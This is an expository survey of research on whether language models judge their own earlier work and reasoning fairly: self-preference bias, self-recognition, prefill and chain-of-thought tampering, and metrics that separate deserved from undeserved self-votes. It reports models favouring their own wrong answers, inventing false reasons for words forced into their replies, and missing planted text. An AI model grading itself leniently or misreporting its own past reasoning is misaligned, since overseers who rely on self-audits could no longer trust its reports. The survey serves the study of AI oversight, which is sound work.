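# Can a Language Model Fairly Audit Transcripts of Its Own Earlier Reasoning?

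## What it means for a model to audit itself

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one as a chatbot, but developers also give models finished work, such as an essay, a piece of code or the log of a long task, and ask for a score, a comparison or a yes-or-no answer. Researchers call a model in that role a judge. The judge is often the same model that did the work, so it matters whether it grades that work as strictly as it would grade anyone else's.

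Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands for a programmer, often review their own changes before merging them into the shared code. In safety testing, developers put a model in staged situations and have a model, sometimes the same one, grade the resulting behavior. In training, a model's criticism of its own answers can help determine which habits the next version keeps. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a use with more immediate consequences, in which some systems ask a model whether the action it has just proposed is safe and use the answer to decide whether the action goes ahead.

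### The text a model has of its own past

A language model does not remember doing its earlier work, as a person checking last week's work would. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. Any other information it uses must be in its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". A conversation exists only because software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

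Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses, as in the board game Mastermind. In all five games, the assistant said it had chosen a number but later gave contradictory answers, with the first contradiction appearing between the fourth and seventh turns. They argue that it never had a number. Writing one in the chat would have revealed it, and a choice that is never written as text isn't stored in the hardware either, because the servers compute their working cache entirely from the text so far and the fixed weights.

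*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves the general point. Suppose two secret words both fit everything in the conversation so far, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. A model that works from the visible conversation alone has the same input whichever word it supposedly picked, so its reply cannot be right for both.

A model can access its own past only as text. If a user asks why it deleted a file an hour ago, the model reads the record of the deletion and writes an explanation that fits, much as an outside reader might. Unlike an outside reader, however, it has the same weights that produced the work, so it judges that work with the same habits and gaps.

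The record being audited is the transcript, which contains the messages, the tools the model used and what they returned, and sometimes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or between its answers. Whether the chain of thought is included matters a good deal for auditing reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period of GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which messages carry over from turn to turn but reasoning does not. OpenAI's later documentation lets developers pass earlier reasoning back to models that support it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while older ones lose it. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, developers who want a Gemini model to have its full context should send an encrypted version of its reasoning back with each request.

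Losing earlier reasoning can greatly affect a model's performance. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The test software had discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model still had a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old history instead of cutting it off, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Under the original setup, if the model had been asked to audit the reasoning behind its third move, it would have had no record of that reasoning but could still have produced a fluent answer.

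When someone outside Anthropic or OpenAI has one of their models audit its old reasoning in a new conversation, the audit usually covers only a summary. Both companies show outside developers at most a summary of the chain of thought, and at Anthropic a different model writes it. The full version is sent in encrypted form. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning that either of them produces. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if a developer using a recent model alters the earlier conversation, the service returns an error, or removes the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. With downloadable weights, whoever runs the model has the full text of its reasoning.

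### Four degrees of "own"

"The model's own work" can mean several things, depending on how much the judge shares with the author.

| Degree | How the work reaches the judge | What judge and author share |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | The model writes the work and the verdict in one response | Weights, conversation and the reasoning under way |
| Earlier turn | The work stands in the conversation as the assistant's message, and the user then asks for a verdict | Weights and conversation; the earlier reasoning only where the service keeps it |
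| Fresh context | The work arrives in a user's message in a new conversation | Weights |
| Same family | A related model from the same developer receives the work | Training data, methods or a base model |

Programmers already choose between these arrangements. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, recommends a fresh context for review, on the grounds that Claude then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". The reviewer gets the change and the criteria, but not the reasoning behind the change. It may therefore object to a decision that looks odd but is sound.

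Experimenters can present a piece of work in a conversation as written by someone other than its real author. For example, they can paste another model's code into the conversation as though the assistant had written it, or show a model its own code as a stranger's. Khullar and colleagues call a test on-policy when the judge rates something it generated itself, and off-policy when the material came from another model or a person. They also separate explicit signs of authorship, such as the sentence "you wrote this", from implicit ones, such as placing the work in an assistant turn.

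The boundary of a model family is less clear. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes self-verification from verification within a family and across families, but it counts a base model and its further-trained version as different families because the two often behave so differently. Two models with the same brand name may therefore be less alike than readers would expect.

### What would make an audit fair

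Human auditors face a version of this problem. The US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards describe a "self-review threat", the risk that auditors who provided other services to a client will not properly evaluate their own earlier judgements. This threat can exist even with no money at stake, and the standards list financial interest as a separate threat.

For a model, a fair audit has to meet two conditions:

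1. The verdict on a given text does not depend on who wrote it.
2. The auditor catches faults in its own work as often as equal faults in others' work.

"Equal" here means equally serious. In symbols, the second condition is

P(flag | fault, own work) = P(flag | equal fault, another's work)

An experimenter can test the first condition by keeping the text the same and changing only the signs of who wrote it. Testing the second requires an independent way to locate the faults, such as a program that tests the code, errors planted on purpose, or human ratings.

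*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured something close to the second condition. It used a criterion from research on fair classifiers called Equal Opportunity, which requires a classifier to recognise deserving cases at the same rate in every group. GPT-4 judged pairs of replies, one of them its own, from conversations in which people had already picked the better reply. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them 94% of the time (1,852 of 1,960 cases). When they preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42% of the time (118 of 278). The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of bias.

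That is a big gap, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 broke the second condition, because the measure doesn't ensure that the faults are equal. People preferred GPT-4's reply in about seven out of eight cases, so in the rest its reply may well have been only slightly worse. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while the other model went straight to the list, and people preferred the other model's reply. Both replies were good, and a judge could reasonably have preferred either.

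A judge can also meet the first condition and still miss its own errors. For example, a model might be asked for the original price of a coat that costs $40 after a 20% discount. If it has learned the wrong rule, it adds 20% of $40 and answers $48 instead of $50. Its arithmetic is correct, but when it checks the solution, it applies the same wrong rule and approves. It would approve the same answer from another source just as readily.

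Suppose this model makes ten errors, seven from the discount rule and three from careless arithmetic, while another model makes two discount errors and eight arithmetic errors. If the first model judges both and catches every arithmetic error but no discount errors, it will catch three of its own ten errors and eight of the other model's ten. It fails the second condition badly without any favouritism, so hiding the author's name would not change the result.

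A model can often be wrong because it correctly carries out a mistaken plan. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, studied how LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, reasoned through school word problems. Two thirds of its wrong solutions contained no false equation, because the error was in the plan. An automatic check of each solution against itself reached an AUROC of 0.741, meaning it had a 74.1% chance of scoring a random right solution above a random wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. But the check flagged wrong solutions with mistaken plans less often than it flagged right solutions. Current models rarely fail on problems this easy, so the two-thirds figure probably doesn't apply to them, but the same kind of error could still occur on problems they find hard.

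A useful audit has to be accurate as well as fair, and a judge can meet both conditions for fairness without being accurate. A judge that approves everything or rejects everything meets them. Anthropic's guide warns of a mild form of indiscriminate rejection, in which a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even in sound work.

### Why a verdict might be lenient

If a model rates its own work higher than other models' work, there are four plausible causes, and they call for different remedies.

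A model may prefer its own work because the work is better. A strong model should prefer its own work to a weak model's most of the time, so that preference is little evidence of bias until other models judge the same work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) made this comparison with short programs. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, chose its own solution over that of the Chinese model DeepSeek 75.2% of the time. Google's Gemini chose Claude's solution in 63.4% of the same pairs, and DeepSeek itself did so in 64.2%, so only about 11 points of Claude's preference are specific to Claude.

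A model may favour its own writing because the text is familiar. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it tends to be lowest for the model's own writing. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and that for most of them it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply. If familiarity is the explanation, a judge would equally favour another writer's text in the same style. The explanation remains untested on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because the team could not obtain its perplexity figures. The familiarity may also be a matter of quite superficial preferences. *Style, Not Self* found that when exactly one of two programs had a built-in description of what it did, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, and that no significant self-preference remained once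 the code's surface features were standardised.

The model auditing a transcript may share a mistake with the model that wrote it. In that case, auditing in a fresh context doesn't help, and a second model helps only if it has learned something different, which is less likely if both models come from the same family.

Or the auditor may respond to signs that it wrote the text. This cause is closest to what people mean by going easy on oneself. Khullar and colleagues designed their experiments with coding agents to isolate it by keeping the action the same and moving it between the user's turn and the assistant's. When style is the only sign of authorship, this cause is hard to separate from familiarity, because rewording a text to disguise its author also makes it less familiar.

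Models may not be lenient toward their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered models corrections to drafts, using a program to confirm that each correction was a real improvement. It compared the decisions of the model that had written the draft, with that history still in its context, with those of a fresh model that had never seen the history. If authorship made models favor their own drafts, the first should have rejected more good corrections. The experiment found no detectable difference across four model families.

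## Do models recognise their own writing and prefer it?

Researchers have suspected that model judges favour themselves since 2023, when GPT-4 was first being used to score other chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared how often six chatbots won under model judges and under human ones. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one 25% higher. They called this "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, but did not conclude that the bias was real, because they had little data, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges that did also favoured some of their rivals. They also noted that a clean test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is still hard to do.

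*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that recent judges that handle images as well as text still tend to score their own answers higher, though those answers could also be better. These experiments, like most of those below, tested finished answers rather than reasoning.

### The news-summary experiment

A judge could favour its own text without being able to recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated whether recognition causes the preference. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarised the same articles.

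Each model judged summaries in two formats. In the pairwise format, it saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and had to say which was better or, in a separate prompt, which it had written. In the individual format, it saw one summary and either rated it from one to five or answered yes or no to whether it had written it. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer. They also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because order strongly affected the models' choices. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

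Without any special training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models. Every model did worse when shown one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could still recognise its own summaries to a useful degree, though it denied writing almost everything, including its own work, while the other two tended to claim whatever they were shown.

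When comparing two summaries, all three models preferred their own, most strongly when the other was written by a human. The team had no human ratings for comparison, but it could compare the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 gives a 70% probability that its own summary is better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 agreed, it would give its own summary 30%, and the two figures would add up to 100%. The actual sums exceeded 100%, so the judges disagreed, each favouring its own summaries.

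In the central experiment, the team changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own writing by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a narrow set of examples. They trained the models to identify their own summaries in pairs from 500 articles, using examples that covered only authorship, not quality. Both models then exceeded 90% accuracy on the other 500 articles. Across the models and amounts of training, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one collection of articles carried over to the other.

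Panickssery and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that causation ran the other way, with models recognising their own summaries by their higher quality. But judges gave summaries by the fine-tuned models an average preference of 0.46 over those by the originals, so the training had not improved the writing. The second was that any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. To test this, the team trained some models on tasks unrelated to authorship (length, number of vowels and ease of reading) and others always to answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so when unrelated training changed recognition, preference changed with it. The last two controls are less informative, because a model that always answers "1" chooses its own summary in one order and the rival's in the other. It therefore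 averages 0.5 on both measures whether or not recognition and preference are linked, as does a model that answers at random.

The last test added a source label to each summary and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. Labels also test something slightly different from recognition, because a model's name carries a reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) raises this objection to a later experiment that used real model names.

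Teaching GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries usually made them prefer those summaries more. This is good evidence that the training affected preference, but weaker evidence that recognition itself causes preference. The training may have made the models more sensitive to features of their own prose, which could raise both recognition and preference scores. Panickssery and colleagues accept that a proof would need tools for tracing the cause inside the model. If recognising a summary leads a model to prefer it, one might also expect recognition and preference to correlate more closely across pairs of summaries as recognition improves. On XSUM, their rank correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2.

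It is also unclear how far the result extends. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier test with pairs of short fables, in which GPT-4 scored below 50% at recognising its own and GPT-3.5 did better. Without human ratings, some of the preference could be a sound judgement of quality. Other researchers later examined this possibility by re-analysing the summary results.

### Familiarity as a rival explanation

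Wataoka and colleagues did have human verdicts, and they proposed that judges reward familiar text, with no need for recognition. They measured familiarity by perplexity. For a text of T tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | everything before it) )

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

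GPT-4 was the most biased of the eight judges tested, with a gap of 0.52. Two small open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, came next. The other five had gaps fairly close to zero, and three of them were slightly biased against their own replies.

To separate familiarity from recognition, the team grouped the pairs by how much the two replies differed in perplexity, then compared pairs that included the judge's own reply with pairs that did not. If recognition mattered, a judge should have favoured its own replies over equally familiar replies by others. Four of the six judges in this comparison showed no significant preference of this kind. In another test, versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did, but that test included none of the Llama models' own replies.

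I find it hard to treat this as a refutation of the summary experiment, because the two teams tested different kinds of model.

The six judges in the perplexity comparison were small models from 2023. Llama 2, a model of similar size, could barely recognise its own writing in the summary experiment. A model cannot favour text for being its own if it cannot recognise it. GPT-4, which was not among the six, was the best at recognising itself in one study and the most biased judge in the other. Familiarity could explain the bias in weaker judges, and recognition could add to it in stronger ones.

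### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

In a fresh context, a model has to infer from the text whether it was the author, a task that *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls "amnesic authorship attribution". Text does contain clues to which model wrote it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that separate programs trained for the purpose can identify the model with high accuracy.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Chinese models, could recognise their own writing without being trained to. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion pieces. Each model then read every text and answered either whether it had written the text or which of the ten models had.

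Since nine texts in ten came from other models, a model could get 90% on the yes-or-no task by always saying no. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never said a text was their own, while Z.ai's GLM said so for nearly half of them. On the naming task, accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, and random guessing would give 10%. On the long texts, 97.7% of the guesses named GPT or Claude models, though these had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models named themselves at all.

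The models' written reasoning suggests why. Several treated GPT and Claude as the top models and credited them with anything well written. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) similarly reports that a rule of thumb about quality outweighed recognition in an earlier experiment with security questions. GPT-5 leaned towards "no" in one case because claiming authorship without certainty seemed unwise, and in another it ruled itself out, saying "gpt-5 isn't released yet".

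So a yes-or-no answer depends on both how well the model can tell texts apart and how willing it is to claim one as its own. A pairwise test removes most of the effect of willingness, because the model has to choose one of the texts. This forced choice probably explains some of the gap between these results and GPT-4's 73.5%, along with the easier comparison with human writing. It can't explain the whole gap, since the naming task also forces a choice. *Style, Not Self*, which used both pairs and single programs, also got largely negative results for recognition of code.

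Newer models may be much better at recognising their own writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) claims in its title that the most capable models can now identify an author from a single text. The near-chance figures from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do with its own transcript.

### How a model can carry a signal it does not report

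A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, can contain information about whether it wrote a text even when it answers that question wrongly. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of three models of about eight billion parameters, built by Qwen, Meta and DeepSeek. When each model saw one text and had to say whether it was the author, average accuracy was 39% for Qwen and 49% for the other two. In the activations, however, the models' own texts and other writers' texts formed clearly separate groups.

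Zhou and colleagues put this down to information lost in the last step, where the model turns its activations into a choice of word. The mathematics of that step makes it easy to see how. If h is the final list of activations, and w and b are the fixed weights for each possible word, then

log [ P(yes) / P(no) ] = (w_yes − w_no) · h + (b_yes − b_no)

The list h has thousands of entries, but the choice between "yes" and "no" depends on only one direction in h. If a model's own texts differ from other texts along a different direction, a researcher can use h to tell the two groups apart even though the model gives the same answer for both.

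But on a mixture of its own texts and ChatGPT's, Qwen scored 33%, well below guessing, so its answers apparently did depend on the source, but in the wrong direction.

The team also built a procedure that inferred who wrote a text from the activations, then edited them so that the model gave the matching answer. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek. Because the procedure, not the model, decided who wrote each text, these figures show how much information about authorship the activations hold, not that the models learned to recognise their own writing.

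Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found an even clearer signal with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over a summary of one or two sentences and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC was 99.2%, even when the model could not see the original article. Perplexity separated the summaries equally well when the article was present, but without it the AUROC fell to 47.9%, no better than guessing. A judge normally sees the question or article, so it can use familiarity as a cue, but an auditor who gets an extract without the original task might not have that cue. The experiment compared each model only with people, so the classifier may have been detecting machine writing in general.

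*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared five models by their entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. The models read replies to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The effect was close to zero in models of about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.) Llama-3.1-70B showed the effect only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. So larger assistant models react differently to their own writing even when nobody asks them about it.

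Models' explicit reports seem to rely on something other than surprise and entropy. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, and started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that someone else had written the opening. The researchers then replaced its stored processing of the question with its processing of a request to describe haggis, and it stopped reporting this. The part of the change related to surprise and entropy had no effect on the model's reports by itself, while the rest of the change reproduced the whole effect.

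This may reconcile Wataoka and colleagues' findings with those of Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They found that perplexity was a poor predictor of which texts a small Llama model claimed as its own. They also found a direction in its activations that they could use to make it claim or disown a text, whoever had written it. If favouring familiar text and claiming authorship are separate processes, a judge could favour its own text because it is familiar and still deny writing it when asked. Asking a judge whether it recognises a transcript would then be a poor check for bias.

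Llama-3.1-70B seems to recognise the usual style of its assistant persona, and not everything that its weights can produce. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero for human ones. When the model wrote in the character of a librarian, its default persona claimed the results with a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.05 for a pirate. Familiarity was not enough to make the model claim a text, since it did not claim famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, that were extremely predictable to it. The samples were small, with about 30 summaries for each condition.

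### When the conversation supplies the author

In a continuing conversation, a model doesn't have to rely on style, because the chat format labels every message as the user's, the assistant's or the system's (the developer's instructions). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical text in each of the three positions and looked at how 25 open-weight models processed it. In 13 of them, the activations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also say that the message was theirs. The other six did not, and none of the 12 models without this distinction recognised its own messages.

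Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in its own turn, and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. Li and colleagues then found the eight directions in each layer along which assistant and user messages differed most, and replaced the assistant message's values along them with the user's. This reduced the rate at which models claimed the message to 7% or less in all seven set-ups. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message, although the size of the effect varied a lot.

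The mark also affected behaviour when no one asked about authorship. In a number-guessing game, one message said that its writer had chosen the secret number. A model should act as the chooser if it wrote the message and start guessing if the user did. Editing the mark changed which role the models took.

None of this required the model to have written the text. Li and colleagues' result is about the position of a message, so a model that carries the mark will treat someone else's words as its own if they appear in its turn. Conversely, when a user pastes a real transcript into a fresh context, the model's own words lack the mark.

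### Words put in a model's mouth

Developers can write part of an assistant's reply and have the model continue from there, which researchers call prefilling. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling to examine how a model decides whether it meant to say something. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, and the models typically called it an accident.

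Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes claimed to have intended it, inventing a reason. Injecting an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and injecting "bread" after the forced reply had no such effect. So the model's answer depended on something it had computed before the reply, and not only on whether the word fitted the conversation.

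This is some evidence that a model can check its past output against an earlier intention, at least within one conversation, where its processing of the earlier text is still available. But Lindsey describes the introspective abilities in these experiments as highly unreliable, and the invented reasons for saying "bread" show that a fluent account of a past decision can be false. A fresh-context auditor probably can't check the earlier intention at all, since it processes the transcript as someone else's message.

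Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer passages. They used harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier turn, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its past text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged unaltered text.

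The model often went back to its usual preference without reporting the planted text, and perhaps without noticing it. When the planted text was a false earlier turn, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases. Style mismatches mostly affected whether models reported the planted text, while preference mismatches mostly affected whether they abandoned the planted position. Under the most helpful prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the plants in reasoning, so the lower figures understate its ability. For closed models such as Claude, however, the planted "reasoning" was visible text between thinking tags, not the model's real hidden reasoning.

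Results were less consistent for records of coding work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record as their own if the task in it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the records, including most of those of its own successful work. Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising authorship came from accidental formatting clues. The test software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, for example, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue. The link with success is a problem for self-auditing because a model may be least likely to identify work as its own when that work went wrong.

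To remove such accidents, Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations and gave 14 models the same material. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the prompt only asked the models to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. An auditor that hasn't been warned about tampering is therefore likely to accept an altered record as its own.

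### Edits to the chain of thought

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, come closest to testing whether a model recognises its own reasoning. They had four open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model, reason through science questions, general knowledge questions and competition mathematics. They then altered half of the chains of thought by removing the second half of the chain, adding an irrelevant step, or replacing the whole chain with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

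Without a warning, the models detected the changes no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and the difference was often not statistically significant. On the science and general knowledge questions, they mostly missed even the removal of half the reasoning. They also mostly missed the substitution of another model's entire chain of reasoning, which is the most direct test in the set of whether a model recognises its own writing.

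Napa and colleagues also gave each model altered and unaltered reasoning by other models. If a model could recognise its own way of reasoning, it should have detected changes to its own reasoning more easily. No model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own reasoning than to other models', and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning.

In a separate test, the team told the models what kind of change it had made and asked them to locate it. The models located an irrelevant extra step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a missing or reworded step only a few per cent of the time. They seem to have been looking for anything odd, whoever wrote it. In a related test, detection dropped well below chance when the extra step was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the step before. This is a worrying weakness in an auditor, since a faulty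 step in real reasoning is more likely to be a plausible non sequitur than an unrelated remark.

The experiment left out the leading closed models, which may be better at recognising their own reasoning, because their developers don't let outsiders alter the chain of thought. The four models it covered could hardly tell their own reasoning from anyone else's, so recognition probably wouldn't make them judge it more leniently in a fresh context. Familiarity still could, even without recognition. Napa and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured only whether models noticed changes and did not ask them to rate the reasoning.

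## Separating self-preference from poor judgement

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, and the news-summary experiment did not rule this out. Later researchers used questions with known answers, so they could separate a judge's deserved votes for itself, where its answer was the better of the two, from harmful ones, where it was the worse. These experiments tested finished answers, some of which included a short worked solution, but none included a reasoning model's full chain of thought.

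### Preferring the better answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters from the downloadable Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The questions were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions of fact, and programming tasks that the team could check by running the code. The judge saw each pair of answers twice, once in each order and without names, and could pick one or call a tie. If it picked a different answer each time, the team counted the result as a tie.

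Models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons and Qwen2.5-3B in under 2%. Qwen2.5-72B was usually right to choose its own answer. When it did so in pairs with exactly one correct answer, its answer was the correct one 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% in factual questions and 85% in code. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 52%, 33% and 53%.

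A judge can have a high deserved share and still be unfair. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 such pairs and votes for itself every time. Its deserved share is 90%, yet it judges the other ten pairs wrongly. So Chen and colleagues also measured how often judges chose their own answer when it was wrong and the rival's was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time in mathematics, 73% in factual questions and 63% in code. Llama-3.1-8B did so 30%, 48% and 65% of the time. In mathematics and factual questions, the models that were wrong least often were the most likely to choose their own wrong answer, but this trend was weak in code.

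The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It averages the rates against seven rivals, which were 100% for five of them and about half for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of the 100% rates probably come from a handful of problems.

In these runs the judges had to give their verdicts immediately. When Chen and colleagues let them reason step by step first, the harmful rate fell. In mathematics it dropped from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B. The improvement on factual questions was often small (73% to 69% for Llama-3.3-70B), perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks. Versions of these models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates, down to 5% in code. But they were judging their own answers rather than the original models' answers, so part of that drop may be because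 they made different mistakes.

### How a weak judge can look biased

By definition, every harmful vote concerns a question that the judge got wrong. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer about half the time, which produces a harmful rate of about 50% even though authorship had no effect on its votes.

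Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compare such a judge to a student taking a multiple-choice exam on material the student has not mastered. To isolate the guessing, they first break the bias into parts. For a judge, a rival and a set of questions, let

- SP be the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer being better;
- Acc be the share of questions on which its answer really is better;
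- LSP, for "legitimate self-preference", be the average probability it gives its own answer on those questions;
- ILSP, for "illegitimate self-preference", be the average probability it gives its own answer on the questions where the rival's is better.

A judge with no bias would give itself exactly as much as it deserves, so the bias is SP − Acc. Since SP is Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP, this works out as

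Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term is the share of votes that the judge wrongly gives itself, and the second is the share that it wrongly gives its opponent. For a judge with Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.40 and LSP = 0.85, the first term is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and the second is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the bias is 0.07. This judge gives itself 67% of the votes when it should give itself 60%.

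The two terms can cancel. If this judge's LSP were 0.73 instead of 0.85, its bias would be about zero, but it would still favor its own wrong answers just as often. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP, which is nearly the same as the harmful rate that Chen and colleagues measured, except that ILSP averages probabilities and the harmful rate counts votes.

To find out how much of ILSP has to do with the self, the team swaps in a stand-in. For each question the judge got wrong, they take another model's wrong answer to the same question and pair it with the same rival answer. The question is just as hard for the judge, but neither answer is its own. If s is the probability that the judge gives to an answer when the rival's answer R stands beside it, the self-preference on that question is

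Δs = s(own wrong answer, R) − s(another model's wrong answer, R)

Where several models got the question wrong, the team averages over them. Suppose the judge in the example votes for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time. Then only 4 of its 40 points of ILSP come from favoring itself, because it votes for other models' wrong answers often enough to account for the other 36. Those 4 points apply only to the 40% of questions it lost, so they add 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate at which it votes for itself.

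### What the swap left standing

Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier experiments with this control, making 37,448 comparisons in all. Three were the experiment with known answers, the news-summary experiment and a reading-comprehension test. The fourth, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), covered open-ended requests, translation and truthfulness, and used a panel of three uninvolved models to decide which answer was better.

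The table gives their results for the questions with known answers. The first number in each cell is how often the judge favoured its own wrong answer, as a percentage. The second is how many percentage points remain after subtracting how often it voted for other models' wrong answers. The first numbers differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who counted votes and gave each rival equal weight.

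| Judge | Mathematics | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 → −1.5 | 53.9 → 2.8 | 50.1 → −0.4 |
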